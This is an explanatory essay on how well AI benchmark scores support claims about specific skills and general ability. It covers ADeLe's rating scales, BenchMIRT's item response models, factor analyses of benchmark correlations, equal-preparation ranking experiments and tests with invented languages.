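Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested labels by using them to make predictions. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, they had GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales of knowledge and skill, and estimate how hard each item is to guess. They then calculated a model's ability on each scale, defined as the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time. For example, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of natural science.

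Comparing an item's ratings with a model's abilities can then explain individual failures. If a model has an ability of 4 in verbal comprehension and 2 in logical reasoning, it will probably fail an item that demands 3 in verbal comprehension and 4 in logical reasoning, and the likely cause is insufficient logical reasoning ability.

To test the ratings, the researchers trained a separate program for each of 15 models to predict from an item's 19 ratings whether the model would answer correctly. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that the program gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. For comparison, they trained a language model to make the same predictions from the text of the question.

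| Items to predict | Program using the ratings | Language model using the text |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings therefore remain informative on unfamiliar tests, as few skill labels have been shown to do. They transferred less well for some of the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. These figures come from the March 2025 preprint. *Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

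Good predictions don't prove that all 18 labels are correct. The researchers report that just six of the ratings predict about as well as the full set. Many of the scales also rise together, so they may partly measure general difficulty. A rating called "logical reasoning" could predict failure only because GPT-4o gives high ratings to hard questions.

Using a language model as the annotator creates another problem. The preprint reports that GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, with an average of 0.86, but it calls this figure an index of agreement in one place and a rank correlation in another. A rater who is always one level too high would have a perfect rank correlation despite never agreeing with the consensus.

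Even a perfect rater would miss many shortcuts when judging items one at a time. The estimate of how hard an item is to guess is meant to cover obvious clues within that item, but a rater who sees only the item about the guitar can't know that "nobody" signals a contradiction in thousands of others. Ratings of this kind therefore need to be supplemented with a partial-input test.

### Inferring dimensions from right and wrong answers

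The scales start from abilities that people defined in advance. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts this with discovering abilities afterwards in the results. BenchMIRT, a 2026 method from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), takes the latter approach. It needs no skill labels, only a record of which models answered which items correctly.

The method builds on *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams. In the standard version, as *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) sets it out, each model has one ability θ, and each item has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones:

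P(correct) = σ( *a*(θ − *b*) ), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)).

A single θ can mislead when an item rewards two abilities. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an item about harm that also rewards truthfulness, so that the estimated ability blends the two. The multidimensional version gives each model several abilities and each item a separate weight for each of them:

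P(correct) = σ( *a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ − *b* ).

Suppose a developer labels an item "safety", but its fitted weights are 1.5 for reasoning and 0.2 for safety, with *b* = 0.5. Success on this item then depends mostly on reasoning. A model with a reasoning ability of 1 and a safety ability of −1 has a 69% chance of answering correctly, while a model with those two values swapped has a 14% chance.

Plushcap's *BenchMIRT*, a summary of Ai2's announcement, reports that Ai2 analysed the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks of reasoning and safety. Ai2 found two dominant, stable dimensions, which it identified as general reasoning and safety. Two benchmarks usually counted as safety tests, BBQ (social bias) and WMDP (knowledge that could help someone build weapons), were more closely aligned with reasoning. A model may therefore score higher on BBQ because it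 reasons better, not because its developers have made it less biased.

BenchMIRT does not rely on a language model's opinion of the items, but people still have to name the dimensions. It also can't separate skills that always improve together. If every model that is good at negation is also good at pronouns, the two skills will appear as one dimension, even though the items require different knowledge. Two dimensions are enough to question the label "safety", but not to check whether an item labelled "coreference" tests coreference.

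The dimensions can also change with the choice of models. Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier studies of this kind found different factors within months of each other as new models appeared. They estimate a model's ability from that model's answers alone, so adding other models doesn't change the estimate.

### Publishing the evidence with the label

A test description should keep the intended skill separate from the evidence that the items require it. For the housing charity's benchmark, an entry with invented figures might read:

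"Two housing lawyers independently judged that an adviser would need the skill 'following exceptions' for each of the 200 items labelled with it. Choosing the clause that shares the most words with the question gives the right answer for 62% of these items. The best system we tested in November 2026 scored 91%, and 88% after we deleted words such as 'unless' and 'except'. We also wrote 100 pairs of items that differ only in the exception, which changes the right answer. The same system got both items right in 54 pairs."

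The first sentence after the heading supports the label as a description of how people answer. The next two show that the 91% is weak evidence that the system follows exceptions, since the system scores nearly as well without the words that introduce them. The 54% on the pairs is a better guide for the charity, because a system that ignores exceptions gives the same answer to both items in a pair and so gets at least one wrong.

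The entry includes the month because a later system may use a shortcut that an earlier one missed. The charity should repeat the checks when it tests a much stronger system. If a language model assigned the labels, the entry should include the model's name and how often people agreed with its labels on a sample.

Most developers can run at least the partial-input test, which needs only the existing items and one trained system. Those who can't can still write "intended skill: following exceptions; not checked for shortcuts". They should then report the result as accuracy on items about exceptions, without claiming that the system can follow exceptions.

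## Whether scores on many tests support a claim of general ability

A model might do well on one benchmark by using a shortcut, but it is unlikely to find a different shortcut for each of forty. This is the best reason to think that many scores together can support a claim of general ability that no single score can. Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve benchmarks covering academic knowledge, programming, instruction following and professional work. Every pair was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

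Because the scores rise and fall together, researchers can summarise them in one number. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes an index that combines many benchmarks into a single measure of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts tests as different as MMLU's exam questions and FrontierMath's advanced mathematics on one scale.

Current models can do a great deal, which is clear without these statistics. They discuss almost any subject coherently and can make a reasonable attempt at almost any programming task. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and they have since proved previously unproved theorems. The narrower question here is whether correlated scores support a claim about tasks that nobody has tested.

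### The latent factor model

Psychologists noticed more than a century ago that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They describe this pattern with a *latent factor model*, which treats test scores as the product of a few hidden abilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes it as

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of a model's scores, and *f* lists the model's level on each hidden ability, or *factor*. The *loadings* in *L* measure how strongly each score depends on each factor. The remainder, *e*, is the part of each score due to chance or to features specific to one test.

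Suppose there is one factor and three tests, with scores measured in standard deviations above the average model. A model with a factor level of 1.5 takes all three. (The numbers are invented.)

| Test | Loading | Predicted score (loading × 1.5) | Actual score | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.9 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 0.15 |
| Inference | 0.8 | 1.20 | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| Arithmetic | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |

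In practice researchers know only the scores and have to infer the loadings from them. If one factor accounts for everything the tests share, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Reading and inference then correlate at 0.72, reading and arithmetic at 0.54, and inference and arithmetic at 0.48. A researcher can recover the loading for reading from these correlations, as √(0.72 × 0.54 ÷ 0.48) = 0.9.

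Kearns uses the model to state what a claim about a particular ability requires. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate with one another, which is *convergent validity*. They should also correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on history or geography tests, which is *discriminant validity*. If all the tests correlate equally with one another, the scores may reflect a general ability, but there is no reason to call it mathematical.

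### One factor or eight

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks, with three differently worded prompts per task. It extracted eight factors from the scores and, with help from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, named each factor after the tasks that loaded most heavily on it. Here are five of the eight.

| Name of the factor | Some of its strongest tasks, with loadings |
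|---|---|
| General language understanding | QQP 0.86, MRPC 0.85, MNLI 0.82, HellaSwag 0.79 |
| Fine-grained entailment and token bias | QNLI 0.92, RTE 0.89, BBQ 0.73, MMLU 0.64 |
| Document reading, retrieval and summarization | CoQA 0.88, XSum 0.86, SQuAD 0.85 |
| Specialized domain knowledge | BoolQ 0.84, MedQA 0.80, OpenBookQA 0.68 |
| Graduate-level reasoning | GPQA 0.68, TriviaQA 0.42 |

The factors hardly change when Maimon and colleagues leave out one task or 30% of the models. They also ran held-out models on only 12 tasks and used the factors to estimate the scores on all 44, with a mean squared error of 0.095. On this scale, guessing the average for every model would give an error of about 1.

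The factor names are less convincing, and someone who reads only them would get a poor idea of what the scores are based on. MMLU's exam questions appear under "entailment and token bias", and BoolQ's everyday Google queries have the highest loading on "specialized domain knowledge". MNLI and RTE both test entailment but load on different factors.

Finding eight factors does not rule out a single general ability, because the number of factors depends partly on the method. Maimon and colleagues assume that the eight skills are uncorrelated, so a general ability that raised every score would be spread over several of them. Two invented tests show how the same data can fit either a single general ability or several uncorrelated skills.

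| Test | First description: general ability | First description: reading versus arithmetic | Second description: reading ability | Second description: arithmetic ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Arithmetic | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

With several factors, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. The first description gives 0.80 × 0.80 − 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.48, and the second gives 0.85 × 0.28 + 0.28 × 0.85, which is also 0.48 if the loadings are not rounded. Researchers could therefore report either a strong general ability or two separate skills, and more scores on these tests would not show which description is right. To choose, they would need other evidence, such as whether training a model in arithmetic also improves its reading.

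Maimon and colleagues compared their eight skill scores with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences between their answers. For 13 models, the average of the skill scores correlated with the ranking at 0.73, but a plain average of the task scores correlated more strongly, at about 0.86. They attribute this to a few tasks that resemble what Arena users ask. They may be right, but the comparison isn't evidence that the eight skills are better than a plain average.

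### Size and release date

Kearns argues that a general factor in model scores may mostly reflect model size. In his analysis of the Open LLM Leaderboard, as reported by Zhu, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared, and it correlated with the number of parameters. When Kearns subtracted from each score what the model's size would predict, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

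In a group of schoolchildren of different ages, those with large vocabularies would also be better at arithmetic, largely because both improve with age. Controlling for age would shrink the correlation, but twelve-year-olds would still be better than six-year-olds at both. Similarly, if models' scores on different tests correlate because of model size, larger models are still broadly better, but the correlation is weaker evidence that two models of the same size will keep the same order from one test to the next.

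Size is only part of the explanation. A correlation of 0.48 remained after Kearns removed its effect. He also cites a 2024 study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in which size explained only 25% of the variation in the general factor. Kearns therefore proposes a statistical model in which size influences a few abilities, and these abilities produce the scores with some error. Allowing for complexity, it fitted the leaderboard data better than an ordinary factor model. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar tasks better than an earlier method that reduces benchmark scores to a few abilities without accounting for error in them.

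Developers rarely publish the sizes of leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead. He took scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and removed entries with too few scores. Of the 421 that remained, 96 had results on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu extracted three factors from these 96. The first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share by 14.9 percentage points. Zhu had set a threshold of 15 points in advance, so he reported the prediction as failed.

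### Two tests of the same benchmarks

Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks are meant to represent paid professional work or long tasks that require software tools. He tested in two ways whether these "economic" benchmarks measure something that a general score leaves out.

The structural test was whether the four form a factor of their own. Zhu kept only factors larger than those in random data of the same size. Just one passed, so by this rule there is no separate economic ability.

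For the predictive test, he hid the scores on one economic benchmark at a time and predicted them from the other eleven. He made one set of predictions with a single general factor and another with three factors. Using three factors lowered the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), again on a scale where guessing the average gives about 1. This advantage was modest, and the single factor did better under a family of prediction methods that fitted the data less well. With the best-fitting methods, three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than one factor did.

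The two results are compatible, although Zhu presents them as opposite verdicts on the validity of economic benchmarks. The predictive test suggests that a single overall score leaves out some useful information about the models, and the structural test suggests that this missing information isn't an ability specific to economic work. A company choosing a model for its accounts department therefore shouldn't rely only on an overall score, but it also has no reason to add up the four economic scores and call the total "professional ability".

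The test was also less demanding than it could have been, because when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still available to predict it. Hiding all four at once would have shown how well academic tests alone predict economic ones. The 96 entries can also include the same model at several settings, so they contain less information than 96 separate models would.

### Giving every model the same preparation

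Epoch AI offers two explanations for the correlations. Models may have an underlying general ability, or companies may work on every subject at once, for example by buying training data for each, so that unrelated abilities improve together.

An experiment by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, supports the first explanation. They ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, then trained every model on the same examples from each benchmark and ranked them again. The average Kendall's τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks put about 76% of the pairs of models in the same order before the training and 88% after it. The share of variation along a single dimension rose from 70% to 86%. If the rankings had agreed only because some companies had prepared for all the benchmarks, equal preparation should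 have weakened the agreement.

This is fairly strong evidence that these models differ in something general, probably connected with the amount of computation used to train them. But a short course of training can't cancel every difference in what models learned before. The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and these size differences make agreement easier to find than it would be among today's leading models.

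The scores before the extra training weaken the case for narrower labels. Language understanding benchmarks agreed with one another at 0.54 on average and with mathematics benchmarks at 0.52. Question answering benchmarks agreed slightly less with one another (0.61) than with science benchmarks (0.66). The categories therefore had little or no discriminant validity. Anyone who uses a model without further training also has to rely on these lower figures.

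### What a common factor leaves out

A common factor describes differences between models. In the example with three tests, the arithmetic score of 0.90 means 0.90 standard deviations above the average model. If that average is 60% and the standard deviation is 10 points, the predicted accuracy is 69%. On a harder arithmetic test with an average of 20% and the same standard deviation, the predicted accuracy is 29%. The factor level and the loading are identical in both cases, so a buyer cannot use either to determine whether the model is good enough.

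An ability that all models have, or that all of them lack, does not affect the general factor. Suppose every available model ignores the word "unless" in tenancy agreements. They would all get the housing charity's items on exceptions wrong, and a test on which every model gets the same score does not correlate with any other test. The charity could pick the model with the highest score on the general factor and still give its tenants bad advice.

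The factor also depends on which tests went into it. Zhu limits his conclusions to models with results on all twelve benchmarks. A model can rank near the top of these and still score near chance in some of the languages covered by Global PIQA, if none of the twelve benchmarks tests those languages. Raji and colleagues' objection that nobody sampled the tasks from a defined whole therefore applies to a factor as much as to an average.

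Factors estimated from older models can also fit newer ones less well. Maimon and colleagues estimated their factors from 48 models and used them to reconstruct the scores of newer ones. The error was 0.10 for the original 48 models and 0.32 to 0.42 for the newer ones. They conclude that the skills are largely stable across generations, but an error three or four times as large is a good reason to recalculate the factors before relying on them for a new model.

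With these limits, a high factor level supports a broad comparison. A buyer can expect the model to beat most others on a new test that resembles those in the analysis. The buyer needs to know each benchmark's task and data source, and often needs a new test, to predict how often the model will be right or how it will handle contracts if none of the tests included them.

### Hardt's case for rankings

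In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who co-authored the experiment with equal preparation, writes that he thinks benchmarks are better for ranking models than for establishing their abilities. He accepts most of the familiar criticisms, including that developers exploit quirks in the data and that high scores are misleading about what models can do. But he also thinks benchmarks drove real progress, and he asks how they could have done so despite these flaws.

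Hardt takes his answer from image recognition. Systems that did better on ImageNet also did better on many other collections of pictures, although their accuracy varied across collections. Researchers also built ImageNot, a collection of messy web images chosen to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main systems of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the systems ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt therefore calls rankings, rather than scores, "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks. Systems tested on SQuAD also mostly kept their order on product reviews, even though their scores dropped.

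Hardt does not think this stability extends to collections of many tasks for language models. Developers train on different and often secret parts of the internet, so a weaker model may score higher because it has seen more material like the test. Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another difficulty, which Hardt compares to the problems of voting systems. Suppose an overall ranking gives a model one point for every rival it beats on each of three tasks.

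| Task | Order when only A and B compete | Order after C and D join |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Inference | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Arithmetic | B, A | B, C, D, A |
| Total points | A 2, B 1 | B 7, A 6, C 4, D 1 |

Adding two weaker models moves Model B ahead of Model A, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging the scores themselves, as GLUE does, avoids this problem. But the result depends on how the scores are scaled, and averaging can't remove real disagreements between tasks, such as the reversed rankings that BenchBrowser found for items about Hinduism.

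Hardt proposes giving all models the same preparation before ranking them. The resulting ranking is useful to someone who plans to train a model further, because it indicates what each model could achieve. It is less useful to a clinic that will use a commercial chatbot unchanged. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

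Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* makes a related distinction between the order of the systems, the level of their scores and the construct. Each needs its own evidence. Hardt's examples support claims about the order of image recognition systems, but even a perfectly stable order wouldn't show that the best system understands pictures, because all the systems could be poor at it.

### A network of tested relations

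Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers what would justify calling a score a measure of reasoning. He draws on Cronbach and Meehl's idea of a *nomological network*, a set of stated relations between constructs and what people can observe. On this view, "reasoning" gets its meaning from its place in the network, so researchers have to say how it relates to memory, knowledge and particular tasks, and then check whether scores fit those relations.

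Freiesleben prefers this to two other accounts of validity. One, from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, requires the ability to exist inside the test taker and to cause the score. That is hard to establish for language models, because researchers studying their internals have mostly identified mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or a particular landmark. Freiesleben thinks the other account, the tradition behind Kane's validity argument, gives too little help in working out what "reasoning" means, though he allows that the approaches can complement one another.

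He recommends that researchers draw up the network before they write any test items. For reasoning, he would start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. The theory places narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and one general ability at the top. A test of number sequences alone would cover only a small part of reasoning, and researchers could see from the network which parts were missing.

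A theory of human abilities may not fit language models. Freiesleben acknowledges this but wants to start from the human theory because readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense anyway. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac tried to sort benchmark scores into abilities from this theory and could not find an acceptable fit. They settled on a general factor and a second factor that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge. The human theory's prediction therefore failed, at least on those benchmarks, and anyone who uses its terms for language models should take this into account.

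Some relations are also much better tests than others. When nearly all benchmarks correlate, a prediction that reasoning scores will rise with memory scores is almost certain to succeed, so its success means little. Predictions that could easily fail are more informative. A developer who claims that a model has a general reading ability might predict that:

- scores on contracts and scores on novels will agree more closely with each other than with scores on arithmetic;
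- training the model to follow exceptions in contracts will help it with exceptions in recipes;
- changing the names in a passage will make no difference, but changing "unless" to "if" will.

If the first prediction fails, the developer has to give up the label "reading" or explain the failure. BenchMIRT reported such a failure in two benchmarks known as safety tests, which depended more on reasoning. If the predictions succeed for many kinds of text, they support the broader claim in a way that an average score can't. Freiesleben points out that this testing is easier with models than with people, since a researcher can give the same model as many tests as necessary.

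### Invented languages

One way to check a claim of general language ability is to test models on a language that none of them has seen. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages in ordinary English and asked models to use them. The descriptions combined rare features with ones that no known language has, and the prompts contained no sample answers. In a simpler, hypothetical language, speakers might make a sentence negative by repeating its last word. A model that only continues familiar word patterns would wrongly write "not".

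The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a basic Llama model, and Qwen with and without step-by-step thinking. Each produced 50 answers per rule. Although these models write fluent English, they often struggled. Some did much better than others, and one of the two translation tasks was clearly harder. But their answers generally moved towards what the rules required, and a few translations matched the answer key exactly.

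Despite the failures, Zimmerman and colleagues reject the view that language models are merely "stochastic parrots", a popular term for systems that string words together according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. They argue that such a system could not produce the correct answers, because familiar patterns often lead to different ones. They conclude that models can form some abstractions from the meaning of an instruction, but say explicitly that this isn't evidence of humanlike understanding.

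The successes are enough for this conclusion, because a few clear cases can show that models *can* do something. A claim of general language ability would need high success rates across a stated range of rules, which these results don't show. Quoting GPT-4o's mistakes as a weakness of the best current models would understate what those models can do.

Newer models have done well on some other unfamiliar material. Epoch AI reports that they have improved at puzzles from a game whose name it keeps secret, even though developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. They also rebuild large programs nearly as well in little-used programming languages as in common ones. It is less clear how well they adapt to work that is hard to check automatically. Epoch AI suggests testing this with benchmarks that are demonstrably far from the training data and not difficult for some unrelated reason.
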